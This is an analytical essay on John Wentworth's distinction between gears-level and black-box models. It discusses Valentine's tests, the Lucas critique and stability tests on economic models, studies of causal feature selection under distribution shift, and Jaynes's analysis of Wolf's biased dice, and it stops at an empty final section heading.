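# John Wentworth's "Gears vs Behavior" and the case for modeling a system's internals

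## What a gears-level model is

A gears-level model makes claims about a system's internal parts and how they connect, which someone could refute by looking inside. A black-box model only relates the system's inputs to its outputs. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who publishes mostly on the discussion site LessWrong, drew the distinction in this form in a September 2019 post, *Gears vs Behavior*. He argued there that gears-level models hold up better when conditions change.

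The post's main illustration is a closed gearbox. A crank sticks out of one side and a wheel out of the other, and the task is to predict how the wheel turns from how the crank turns. Wentworth imagines a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, with hundreds of thousands of measurements. The teams train on 70 percent of them, and the organizers hold back the other 30 percent for testing. Several of the best teams then merge their entries into one enormous statistical model, which predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately. Yet nobody could learn from that model what is inside the box, such as whether it has three gears or five.

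The reason is simple mechanics. Suppose the gears sit in a row, each meshing with the next. Where two gears mesh, their teeth pass at the same rate and the gears turn in opposite directions, so N₁ω₁ = −N₂ω₂, where N is a gear's number of teeth and ω its rotation speed. Chain these equations along a row of n gears and every middle gear cancels out:

ωₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ (N₁/Nₙ) ω₁

The wheel's speed depends only on the first and last gears, and its direction depends only on whether the number of gears is odd or even. Three and five are both odd, so a three-gear box and a five-gear box with the same first and last gears have identical behavior, meaning that the same input produces the same output in both. No amount of data about the crank and wheel can tell them apart. That requires a side channel, Wentworth's term for any other source of information about the system, such as taking off the lid and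 counting the gears.

Wentworth argues that the gears are worth modeling even if only the wheel matters, because conditions change. Someone may attach a motor and spin the crank faster than any human could. This is a distribution shift, because the inputs no longer resemble the data used to build the model. Someone may also change the system itself by flipping a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. A person who can see the gears can work out what happens in either case.

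### Valentine's three tests

Valentine, another LessWrong writer, had introduced the metaphor two years earlier, in the May 2017 post *Gears in understanding*. The post explains that people at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, talked about how "Gears-like" a model was. Valentine used the term for how tightly a model's variables constrain one another, a property of the model itself that is separate from its accuracy. The post offers three tests for this property.

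1. Does the model make predictions, and if one of them failed, how much else could you infer from the failure, and how precisely?
2. Suppose one variable had a different value and the model were still accurate. How little sense would that make?
3. If you knew the model was accurate but forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out again?

Valentine also used the example of a box of gears. While the box is closed, turning the left gear counterclockwise might turn the right one either way, and a model of the box does badly on all three tests. If Joe peeks inside and says the right gear will turn clockwise, that is some evidence, and it gets stronger as more people look and agree. Once the lid comes off, the visible gears imply that the right gear will turn counterclockwise. Either Joe or the model must then be wrong, no matter how many people agree with him. If the gear does turn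 clockwise, only a limited range of mistakes could explain it, such as the second gear sliding along a track instead of rotating.

The tests also apply to subjects with no physical parts, such as arithmetic. A child who carries the 1 when adding 25 and 18 only because the teacher said so can easily imagine arithmetic working without that step. Once the child understands that the 1 is the ten from 5 + 8 = 13, they can't imagine arithmetic working without it, and they would work out the step again if they forgot it.

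Valentine doubted that the list of tests was complete, and told a puzzled reader in the comments that no precise definition was available yet. A participant in a 2021 LessWrong discussion, *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, wrote that readers in those comments had offered several definitions that did not overlap, and that Valentine had seemed confused too.

### Wentworth's two criteria

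Wentworth once told someone that their model had no gears in it. The person knew the phrase and agreed that the model was fairly black-box, but wondered whether a black-box model could still be gears-like in some respects. Wentworth wrote *Gears vs Behavior* in response, and it gives two criteria for a gears-level model.

Even if a gears-level model correctly predicts all of a system's externally visible behavior, looking inside the system could still falsify it. If someone could learn the whole model from behavior, without any side information, it is not a full gears-level model.

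The first criterion depends on the condition that the model predicts all the behavior correctly. Suppose the rule is that the wheel turns twice as fast as the crank. Opening the box and finding gears in a ratio of three to one would count against this rule, but it would already have failed to predict the behavior. The claim that there are three gears in the box, however, can be wrong even when every prediction about the wheel is right. The second criterion more or less follows from the first, because if two different insides produce the same behavior, nobody can tell from the behavior alone which of them is in the box.

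One reader of the post pointed out that a machine-learning system can learn the general rule that the wheel turns twice as fast as the crank, instead of just memorizing a wheel speed for each crank speed. That rule may well give good predictions outside the range of the data. By Wentworth's criteria it is still a black-box model, since three gears, five gears, or a belt and two pulleys would all satisfy it. The rule does rather well on Valentine's tests, though. Given the speed of the crank, only one wheel speed is coherent, and anyone who forgot the wheel speed could recompute it. The rule does badly only on the first test, because a failed prediction would give no hint of what had gone wrong.

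Two comments in *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?* concern models of this sort. One commenter thought that "mechanistic" could cover a single equation with no moving parts, whose user would not know how to alter it when the underlying process changes. Another brought up perpetual motion, where a rigorous argument can lack gears. Someone who believes in the conservation of energy can dismiss a proposed perpetual-motion machine with full confidence without knowing which part of it fails.

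Conversely, a model can pass both criteria because of an irrelevant claim. Suppose we add "the gears are made of brass" to the contest-winning model. The new model passes because opening the box could refute it and no one could have learned it from crank-and-wheel data. But the brass plays no part in predicting the wheel, so the new model predicts exactly as well as the old one and is no more help when the motor is attached to the crank. Valentine's tests reject this model because changing brass to steel wouldn't require any other change to it, and someone who forgot the metal couldn't work it out from the rest of the model.

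This casts doubt on Wentworth's claim that his definition points to the same thing as Valentine's. The fitted rule passes two of Valentine's three tests and fails Wentworth's criteria, while the model with the brass does the reverse. In his December 2020 review of his own post, Wentworth defined gears-level models slightly differently, as models with internal structure that itself makes predictions about the world. That wording seems to exclude the brass, if the predictions must include some about the wheel.

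Models that average other models are harder to classify. A commenter on one of Wentworth's later posts described predicting people's conduct by averaging a game-theoretic model, a model based on loyalty and a record of what had happened before, with no idea how the three fit together. The result felt like a black box to the commenter even though its components had gears. Wentworth agreed, and said that the classification depends on the model's top-level division, so a model whose top level just averages its components is a black box, whatever those components are.

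That verdict does not quite follow from his 2019 criteria. Suppose someone averages a three-gear model and a five-gear model of the box. If they average only the predicted wheel speeds, the result contains no claim about the inside and Wentworth is right. But if the weights are degrees of belief, say 60 percent on three gears and 40 percent on five, finding seven gears would refute the model even if it had never missed a prediction about the wheel. The first criterion requires that a gears-level model be refutable in this way.

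As a fallback, Wentworth suggested applying the labels "gears" and "black box" to each level or component of a model rather than to the whole model. The average is then a black box at the top level with gears one level down. This approach is easier to apply to real models, most of which are mixtures, but it fits poorly with his view that every model is either gears-level or a black box.

### Binary, or a matter of degree?

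Valentine had been explicit that the property comes in degrees. *Gears in understanding* describes a spectrum from a "random smattering of unconnected facts" to a clear axiomatic system. The example is Valentine's mother, who likes learning about history. A stranger could only memorize that fact, but Valentine could make an educated guess at it from the rest of her character. Valentine could not derive what she is feeling right now, so Valentine's model of her has some gears and lacks others.

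In the 2020 review, Wentworth wrote that the distinction between gears and no gears is binary, not a sliding scale, a position he had already defended against a commenter named Kaj. Kaj argued that every gears-level model has black-box components and that a mostly black-box model may include some gears. Kaj's example was a wheel with adjustable weights on a slope. Someone could find good settings for one slope by trial and error, or could find by experiment an equation that covers many slopes. The equation is more gears-like than the settings, but the laws of physics behind it remain a black box, and if the fundamental constants changed, it would no longer show how to adjust the weights. On this view, all reasoning stops at some unexplained assumption, and models differ in how widely their assumptions apply.

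Wentworth replied that any model has a lowest level, where it treats the pieces as unbreakable, and that a black-box model has only one piece there. Going from one piece to two is a change in kind, because a black-box method works on any system, while a two-part model works only on systems that actually divide that way. Someone therefore has to check that no hidden influence passes between the parts. The benefit is that the model can predict what one half of a gearbox will do after a hammer hits the other half, even if nobody has seen that happen. By this standard, game theory applied to people is gears-level because it includes more than one agent, even though it treats each agent as a black box and Wentworth compared its realism to that of a sled on a frictionless slope.

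The reply he got was that almost any model counts as gears-level if it depends on assumptions and isn't a lookup table, and that in most applications people will want to know how gears-like a model is. A participant in the 2021 discussion said more emphatically that in practice there is a sliding scale, and added that much of what we call a "gear" is itself a black box. The word might refer to metal that obeys quantum mechanics, or to a data structure in a program.

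Both sides can be right, since a property can have a threshold and still vary in degree above it. Wentworth's threshold determines whether looking inside the system could test a model at all, and Kaj's scale concerns how much there would be to test. But the threshold is low, as the reply to Wentworth showed, and nearly every serious model meets it, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Wentworth's own wording in 2019 also suggested that models can be gears-level to different degrees. He wrote of a "full" gears-level model, and said that a physical explanation for some biased dice fell short of being one but still gave some information about their structure.

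### The 2020 revision

If a gear is itself a small black box, one could also treat the whole gearbox as a single piece, or model every atom. In *Anatomy of a Gear* (November 2020), Wentworth asked why a model should stop at gears, and his answer gave him a second definition.

Wentworth starts with the atoms in a tiny patch of metal on one gear. Each atom's velocity has three components, so describing the velocities of n atoms takes 3n numbers, and even a tiny patch has a huge number of atoms. The vibrations of neighboring atoms are correlated, but the correlation typically falls off over a short distance, so nearly all of those 3n numbers are useless for predicting the motion of a patch on the far side of the gear. The average motion of the patch is useful, though, because it gives a decent estimate of how fast the gear is rotating. From the rotation speed, you can roughly estimate the average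 motion of every other patch and learn something about the other gears.

In the language of probability this is conditional independence: two quantities tell you nothing more about each other once you know a third. Write A for the atoms in the patch, B for atoms far away and ω for the rotation speed. Then, to a good approximation,

P(B | A, ω) = P(B | ω)

The rotation speed is a low-dimensional summary of the gear, meaning a few numbers (here just one) that capture everything about a component that affects the rest of the system. In any kind of model, a good gear is a component that has such a summary.

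Engineers build some components to be good gears. A resistor's current should be proportional to its voltage even if the resistor is upside down or near a magnet, so that a circuit designer needs to know only its resistance. Chemists can describe a mixture with a few concentrations instead of the positions of all its molecules, at least until the mixture separates, like oil on water. Wentworth's counterexample is a preindustrial smith who bought iron of unreliable composition. The smith had to know how each supplier had produced the iron or accept inconsistent results, so such a supplier is a bad gear in an economic model.

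Which summary is good enough depends on the question. Rotation speed isn't enough to predict the sound a gear makes when struck, because the sound depends on the gear's vibrations. Wentworth asked readers how temperature fits into the gearbox. One answered that temperature is also a single number summarizing many particle motions, and that it is enough to predict whether something will melt. Wentworth accepted this. The answer implies that rotation speed is not quite a complete summary of a physical gear, because a hot patch is evidence that the rest of the gear is hot too. Adding temperature still leaves only two numbers in place of 3n.

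By December 2020 Wentworth had come to think it better to define gears-level models by how they are built, with their useful properties following from that. The 2019 criteria identify such models by the queries they can address, which he remarked made them a black-box definition. Suppose the middle gear of five breaks. The two gears on the crank side still turn with the crank, and the two on the wheel side still turn with the wheel. Most of the old model still holds because each part affected the others only through a rotation speed. Wentworth still considered the earlier definition basically correct, as a view of the same thing from another side.

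The revision deals with most of the hard cases. The rule that the wheel turns twice as fast as the crank doesn't summarize any components inside the box, so it remains a black-box model. The revision excludes the statement about brass, because a statement with no bearing on any other part of the model doesn't summarize anything. It even handles the weighted mixture of a three-gear and a five-gear model roughly as Wentworth wanted. Independences that hold within each model generally fail in the mixture, because learning about one part changes your mind about which model is right, and so about the other parts.

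This standard is less help with one reader's question, which was how to tell a gear from a gearbox. A whole gearbox driving a mill also has a good low-dimensional summary, so by this standard it is a good gear. Wentworth answered that the choice is a matter of convenience. Brute-force reasoning works well with a few variables and badly with many, so people break a large system into small coupled parts. He admitted that his gearbox was too simple for the choice to matter much. Another reader observed that an engineer designing novel gears for a rocket engine would run each one through finite element analysis, a simulation that divides the metal into many small pieces. This reader suggested that the real question is "what is the lowest-level component I can get away with".

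The new definition also weakens the case for treating the distinction as binary. A summary can be more or less compact and cover a wider or narrower range of questions, and the independence can be more or less exact. Wentworth endorsed the new definition and still called the distinction binary in the same review. These positions are consistent only if the binary distinction is limited to whether a model has more than one piece.

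Another problem is that whether the rotation speed carries everything that matters depends on the physical gearbox, whereas Valentine wanted gears-ness to be a property of models alone and warned that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness". A model that divides the gearbox in two and overlooks a belt running between the halves is gears-level by the 2019 criteria, but its components are not good gears in the 2020 sense. The sensible reading is probably that a gears-level model represents components as independent in this way, though they may not be.

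The community that coined the term has not adopted the revision as its definition. LessWrong's reference page, *Gears-Level*, last edited in October 2025, gives Valentine's three tests and then Wentworth's 2019 criterion. The definition does not mention low-dimensional summaries, and the page advises anyone who wants to use the term to read Valentine's post first, "as the concept is not easily defined".

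## Whether gears-level models hold up better when conditions change

Wentworth's argument covers both distribution shifts and changes to the system itself. A black-box model has a fair chance of remaining accurate after a distribution shift, such as putting a motor on the crank, but a much worse chance after a system change, such as a hammer blow that smashes a gear.

Suppose the contest data cover crank speeds up to 60 turns a minute, with the wheel always turning twice as fast as the crank, and the motor then drives the crank at 600. A decision-tree model treats any speed above its training range like the highest speeds it was trained on, so it would still predict about 120 for the wheel. The rule "twice as fast" predicts 1,200, which is right as long as the gears don't slip or break. Both are black-box models, and both were accurate up to 60. The rule stays accurate at 600 because it happens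 to have the right form, which nobody could have established from the contest data alone.

A hammer blow that breaks the middle gear is a harder case. A row of five gears gives four equations, one for each pair of neighbors, and the fitted rule keeps only their combined result. Someone with the gears-level model can drop the two equations that contain the broken gear and keep the other two. Someone with only the fitted rule has to collect new data, because its single number is now wrong.

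In a comment under *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth compared this to software, where functions that exchange only a few values make a program modular. Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. The system consists of parts that affect one another through only a few quantities.
2. The model divides the system where it really divides.
3. The change alters some parts and leaves the others as they were.
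4. The person using the model knows which parts changed.

The gearbox satisfies these premises so easily that it is hard to notice how strong they are. A fire that warped every gear would violate the third. If someone smashed a gear inside the closed box and nobody knew which one, the fourth would fail, and the gears-level model would give a list of possibilities instead of a single prediction.

Wentworth conceded that black-box models can predict very well when data are abundant and conditions don't change. His ideal case is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out in full, but in theory its predictions become as good as any computable method's as data accumulate, without anyone looking inside the system. Success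 in a prediction contest is therefore poor evidence that a model will still predict well after a hammer hits the box, because the 30 percent of measurements held back for testing come from the same unbroken box as the other 70 percent.

### The Phillips curve

Wentworth's main example comes from macroeconomics. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that between 1861 and 1957, British wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists found a similar relationship between unemployment and inflation, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas noted in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the paper now known as the Lucas critique, that the large forecasting models of the time implied this trade-off was permanent.

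Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had separately warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect the inflation. One equation is enough to show why:

inflation = expected inflation − a(unemployment − natural rate)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate when people's expectations are correct, and *a* measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. If *a* = 1, the natural rate is 5 percent and people expect 2 percent inflation, then inflation is 2 percent when unemployment is 5 percent. If the central bank raises inflation to 4 percent while people still expect 2, unemployment falls to 3 percent, because 4 = 2 − (3 − 5). Once people expect 4 percent, unemployment returns to 5 percent and inflation stays at 4. To hold unemployment at 3 percent, the bank would have to keep inflation two points ahead of expectations, at 6 percent, then 8 and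 so on.

An economist with data only from years when people expected 2 percent inflation would find that inflation = 7 − unemployment. The rule would fit perfectly and imply that 4 percent inflation always brings 3 percent unemployment. But if expected inflation then reaches 8 percent and the central bank brings actual inflation back down to 4, unemployment rises to 9 percent, six points above what the rule predicts. High inflation together with high unemployment is called stagflation, which many countries experienced in the 1970s.

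Lucas explained the effect with a small model of suppliers in many separate markets. Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level, so it can't tell whether a price rise reflects more demand for its product or just inflation. It makes the best estimate it can and produces more only to the extent that it credits its own market. With prices and output in logarithms, the total is

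output = normal output + θβ(price level − expected price level), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here β is how strongly suppliers respond to a better relative price, τ² is how much prices vary between markets, and σ² is how much the general price level varies around what people expected. While average inflation and σ² stay constant, a statistician will find a stable relationship between inflation and output. But a lasting rise in average inflation leaves output unchanged, because the expected price level rises too. More erratic inflation also weakens the short-run effect. If σ² equals τ², θ is 1/2. If σ² then triples, θ falls to 1/4, because suppliers attribute most price rises to inflation.

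This is a gears-level model because it makes claims about what suppliers know and how they decide. Economists call this approach microfoundations, which means explaining economy-wide relationships by the expectations and decisions of individual people and firms.

Lucas accepted that the existing models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting them continually. If an equation's predictions had been too high for several quarters, forecasters lowered its constant term by the average error. These adjustments correct for slow drift, but they give no reason to trust the model's predictions about a policy nobody has tried.

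Lucas showed that the error can be large, using the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies by assuming that every tax change was permanent. But governments use the credit as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects it to end next year has a reason to buy now. Using a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implied. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

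Wentworth described the model that failed as a statistical model with no gears. This fits the Phillips curve on its own, but not the forecasting models Lucas was criticizing. Those had separate equations for consumption, investment, and wages and prices, and economic theory suggested the form of each. Someone could have refuted one of these equations by studying households or firms, so the models had gears by Wentworth's 2019 criteria. Their weakness was that the equations described how people behaved under the old policy. Unlike a gear, which keeps its shape when someone replaces the crank, consumers may change their spending habits when a government changes its tax rules. Lucas therefore looked for stable parts at a deeper level, in what people want and how they form expectations.

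Even at that level, he thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies, because an outsider can't tell what people will come to expect. His method requires people to know and understand the policy rule, which is a strong version of the fourth premise.

### Testing the critique

Stagflation is weaker evidence for gears-level models than Wentworth's account suggests. Phelps and Friedman did predict that the Phillips curve would break down, and that counts for a lot. But many Keynesian economists, including Alan Blinder, blamed much of the stagflation on supply shocks, especially the jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974. If we add a term for such shocks to the equation, inflation can rise with no change in expectations. With expected inflation at 2 percent and unemployment at 6 percent, a shock that adds four points brings inflation to 5 percent. On this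 account, the old curve still broke when conditions changed, but it was missing oil prices as much as expectations.

A more direct test is whether a model's parameters stay the same when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on US data from 1966 to 1997, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's 1979 policy change under Paul Volcker. Their backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from past values of inflation, output and interest rates. Their forward-looking models came from theories of optimizing consumers and firms, and included expectations of the future.

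They fitted each model twice, once with the same parameters throughout and once with different parameters before and after a break. The table gives the resulting p-values, where a low p-value is evidence that the parameters changed.

| Model | Break after the third quarter of 1979 | Break at whichever date fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | below 0.001 |
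| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.0015 | below 0.001 |

Estrella and Fuhrer found that the backward-looking model, the kind Lucas distrusted, was more stable than the other models. It also fit far better. Estimated one equation at a time, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of the variation in output relative to its potential, while the simple forward-looking equations accounted for essentially none. However, the evidence of instability in the simple forward-looking model with a break in 1979 came entirely from the constant terms, and all three models failed when the tests included the parameters of the central bank's policy rule.

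If Lucas was right, the success of a backward-looking model is puzzling. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, investigated this with an artificial economy in which the critique was true by construction. The people in it looked ahead, and the central bank's rule shifted about as much as the Federal Reserve's had. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and found it remarkably stable when he tested it.

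Its parameters depended only slightly on policy. In a simplified version of the economy, the coefficient linking output to the previous quarter's output shifted by 0.28 between a weak and a strong policy rule if people were extremely forward-looking. For two less extreme settings, which Rudebusch placed within the range of empirical estimates, his formula gives shifts of only about 0.03 and 0.08. So a black-box model can still work after the system changes if the change is modest or the altered part has little influence on the fitted relationship.

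Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blamed the tests instead. A new policy changes the size of a model's random errors as well as its parameters, but the usual tests assume the errors' variance stays the same. They simulated an economy whose central bank responded weakly to inflation at first and strongly later, and found that the usual tests were bad at detecting the resulting shift. Once they allowed for the changing variance, the critique mattered in both the simulated data and actual US data.

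This reply restores much of the case against backward-looking models, but it does little to defend the forward-looking ones. Those failed Estrella and Fuhrer's tests even though they fit the data so loosely that a break should have been hard to detect. Estrella and Fuhrer pointed out that a model of optimizing people can be wrong about what they want, what constrains them or how they form expectations. A change in policy can then shift the model's parameters too.

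I think the main weakness in the argument from changed conditions is that a gears-level model can be wrong about the system's gears.

 

A three-gear model of a five-gear box predicts the wheel's motion perfectly until a hammer hits a gear that isn't in the model. After that, the model's detailed predictions about the inside of the box may be worse than no predictions at all.

### Causal predictors in machine learning

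Machine learning provides more cases than macroeconomics because researchers can train a model on one population and test it on another. People often hope that causes will carry over to a new population better than mere correlates. In theory, a model that predicts an outcome from its causes has the smallest possible worst-case error if it includes all the direct causes and the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same.

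Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this hope on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They used existing research to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, which separated the populations by race, they counted four of the 25 features as clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A broader "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and exercise, which can affect diabetes but can also be affected by it. They classed high blood pressure, among other features, as an effect.

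Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy in the new population in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, models limited to clear causes often did little more than predict the more common outcome. Limiting models to clear causes also did not reduce how much accuracy they lost in moving to the new population. In all five tasks whose features included effects of the outcome, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new population. Nastl and Hardt thought the results were compatible with the theory and concluded that data of this kind rarely meet its assumptions.

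In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three of the tasks where causal models had done worst. Many of the supposedly causal features changed their relationship with the outcome between populations, while many of the other features were stable. This suggests that some features were mislabeled or some causes were unmeasured. Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which the non-causal features reversed their relationship with the outcome after training, and the causal model performed better in that case.

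The size of the shift also matters. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy model of skin cancer, in which two causes and two symptoms predict the disease. Both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t in the new population, and the random variation in each variable has a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses all four variables has an average squared error of 1/3 + t²/9, while a model that uses only the causes has an error of 1 however large t is. The causal model is therefore more accurate only when t exceeds √6, or about 2.4. A model that uses the causes and the stable symptom has an error of 1/2 for any t, and is more accurate than the four-variable model once t exceeds about 1.2. As in Rudebusch's simulations, the fitted relationship does well until the change is large.

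Other recent results are mixed. *When Shift Happens* (2025) varied the mix of causes and effects among 50 simulated features and found that standard models held up well, though no method was best everywhere. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to construct new features. Under controlled shifts, its performance fell roughly a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. Those shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which is when causal features should do best. However, the system also kept 91 to 95 percent of its performance when tested on census data from other states or a later year.

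Choosing causal inputs does not make a model gears-level. The diabetes model predicts from education, smoking history, sex and marital status, using a fitted function that does not represent insulin or anything else in the body. In the gearbox analogy, choosing the inputs means claiming that certain shafts enter the box. That claim could be wrong, but it does not describe any parts inside the box that could be kept when another part breaks. Suppose a new drug stopped obesity from leading to diabetes. Someone whose model had a separate component for that step could change it and keep the rest, whereas someone with the fitted function would have to wait for new data. Nastl and Hardt's experiments did not compare these two kinds of model, so they are evidence against causal feature selection as a shortcut but do not test Wentworth's claim about the hammer.

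## How much behavior reveals about the inside

A wrong account of a system's parts can do harm, so it matters how much of that account someone can check without opening the system. Behavior alone can't determine what is inside, as the three-gear and five-gear boxes showed, but Wentworth allowed two partial exceptions. Conditional independence in the data can rule out some internal structures, and a person who already knows how such systems are built can use behavior to choose among a few candidates.

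### Conditional independence

The wheel's rotation might depend on how the crank was turning a moment ago as well as on how it is turning now. Engineers call this kind of memory hysteresis. Wentworth's example of a part that could cause it is a flywheel, a heavy disc that keeps spinning after the push on it stops. The test is whether

P(wheel now | crank now, crank earlier) = P(wheel now | crank now)

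If so, he concluded, the box probably contains no flywheel or other part with memory, unless the part is small or decoupled from the wheel.

However, if the crank always turns at the same speed, nobody can separate the effect of its past from the effect of its present. The test can also miss a large flywheel. If rigid gears link the crank, flywheel and wheel, the wheel's speed is always a fixed multiple of the crank's, however heavy the flywheel is. The flywheel makes the crank harder to speed up or slow down, but it changes the relation between the two rotations only if something between them can slip or stretch, such as a belt. Measuring the force on the crank would reveal the flywheel, but the contest data contain only rotations.

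Wentworth treated this test as one case of probabilistic causal modeling, the largest class of statistical models he knew of that give information about internal gears. Three variables are enough to show its limits. Imagine a sealed box with three shafts sticking out, A, B and C, each turning either fast or slow. B is fast half the time. A matches B 90 percent of the time and C matches B 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. Two mechanisms would produce exactly these data:

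- a chain, A → B → C, in which A drives B and B drives C
- a common cause, A ← B → C, in which B drives both of the others

In both cases A and C match 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and in both they are independent once B is known. Bayes' rule converts one description into the other:

P(A) P(B|A) P(C|B) = P(B) P(A|B) P(C|B)

No amount of watching can distinguish the chain from the common cause, but forcing shaft A to turn fast would. In the chain, C would then be fast 74 percent of the time. With the common cause, C would still be fast 50 percent of the time, because A doesn't drive anything.

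If A and C both drove B instead, A and C would be independent overall but dependent once B was known. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two causal diagrams without hidden variables imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on where two unconnected causes share an effect. Inferring a diagram from data also requires assuming that no two influences happen to cancel out. Even a correct diagram covers only the measured variables, so it can't show how many gears lie between A and B.

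### Wolf's dice

Wentworth's example of strong prior knowledge comes from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who threw a white die and a red die 20,000 times. Wentworth dated the throws to the mid-19th century, and Wolf did publish dice experiments in Bern around 1850. But John Maynard Keynes's description of the 20,000 throws fits a new series that Wolf published in Zürich in 1881–83, according to the bibliography *Rudolf Wolf*. Keynes wrote in 1921 that the dice "were very ill made", in a passage that the blog post *another runner in the night* (2009) reproduces.

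The white die's counts for faces 1 to 6 were 3,246, 3,449, 2,897, 2,841, 3,635 and 3,932. The frequencies in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* (Rau, 2010) give exactly these counts, which also agree with Keynes's remark that the six came up 38 percent more often than the four. A fair die should show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 52.7. The white die's four was 9 standard deviations below expectation and its six was 11 above, both outside the range of roughly two to six given in Wentworth's post *Wolf's Dice*.

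A standard measure of misfit is χ², the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the six faces. A fair die would give about 5, and Wolf's die gave 271. Rau puts the probability density of such a result at around 10⁻⁵⁶.

This shows that the die was biased but not why. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1989) returned to Wolf's data in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, a reprinted 1979 paper, because he was dissatisfied with an earlier analysis. He considered two flaws a dice maker would be likely to introduce, each of which would produce a different pattern in the counts.

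A die may have one axis of a different length, because cutting an even square is easier than making the third dimension match. One pair of opposite faces should then come up at a different rate from the other two pairs. Faces 3 and 4 came up only 5,738 times in total, compared with 7,178 for faces 1 and 6 and 7,084 for faces 2 and 5. The last two totals differ by less than one standard deviation.

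Pips shift a die's center of mass. The maker digs more ivory out of the six than out of the one, so the six side is lighter and should end up on top more often. The effect should grow with the difference in pips between opposite faces, which is five for 6 and 1, three for 5 and 2, and one for 4 and 3. The differences in the counts were 686, 186 and −56. The last has the wrong sign but is small enough to be chance.

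Jaynes's model combines the flaws, with one adjustable number for each:

pᵢ ∝ exp[a(i − 3.5) + b gᵢ], where gᵢ = −2 for faces 3 and 4, and 1 for the others

Wentworth tested a cruder version in which the pips affect only faces 1 and 6. The table gives the best fit of each.

| Face | Observed | Fair die | Effect grows with pips | Effect on 1 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 | 3,225 |
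| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 | 3,566 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 | 2,869 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,915 | 2,869 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 | 3,566 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,852 | 3,906 |
| χ² | | 271 | 9.4 | 6.0 |

Wentworth wrote that the two flaws explain all of the bias, which slightly overstates Jaynes's result. Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, calculates that chance would leave a misfit this large only about 2.5 percent of the time, and suspects a tiny additional flaw. But that suspicion depends on how one models the pips, since chance would produce a larger misfit than the cruder model's about 11 percent of the time. Wentworth guessed that making the effect grow with the number of pips would improve his model, but it makes the fit slightly worse as measured by χ².

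He compared the models by the probability each gave to the data, averaged over the possible values of the model's unknown parameters. This average was 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ for the fair die and 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ for an unrestricted model, in which the six probabilities could be anything. The cruder physical model reached 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 6,000 times higher than the unrestricted one. The unrestricted model can reproduce any pattern the physical one can, but most of its probability goes to patterns that a badly made die would never produce.

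Wentworth did get the direction of the unequal axis wrong. He wrote in his 2019 post that the 3-4 axis was slightly shorter than the others, but in both of Rau's accounts it was longer, and the mechanics support Rau. When a 3 is on top, the 3-4 axis is upright, so if that axis is long, the die rests on one of its smaller faces with its center of mass high, which is less stable. For *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions* (2013), Riemer, Stoyan and Obreschkow threw a 13 by 20 by 23 millimeter wooden block 2,700 times from a dice cup. Each face at the end of the longest axis came up on about 8 percent of throws, and each face at the end of the shortest on about 32 percent.

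If the white die ever turned up, calipers should find the 1-6 and 2-5 axes nearly equal and the 3-4 axis longer. Locating the center of mass would require a balance. Wentworth said the model did not predict the size of the difference, but a formula from Riemer and colleagues gives a rough estimate. It makes the probability of a face proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the block's height with that face on top, divided by the cube root of its volume, and β depends on how people throw it. In the dice-cup experiment, β was 2.69, and with that value Wolf's counts imply that the 3-4 axis was about 8 percent longer than the others. When the same experimental block was dropped from one meter onto polished steel, β was 5.58, which implies a difference of 4 percent. Wolf's counts fit either shape, so narrowing the range would require knowing more about how he threw his dice.

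Other flaws might fit the data as well. For example, heavily rounded edges around faces 3 and 4 might have made those faces rarer, since edge shape also affects the results. Jaynes could use the data to choose among hypotheses only after he had thought of them. Rau likewise concludes that statistics can rank proposed models but "cannot replace the creative act" of devising them.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

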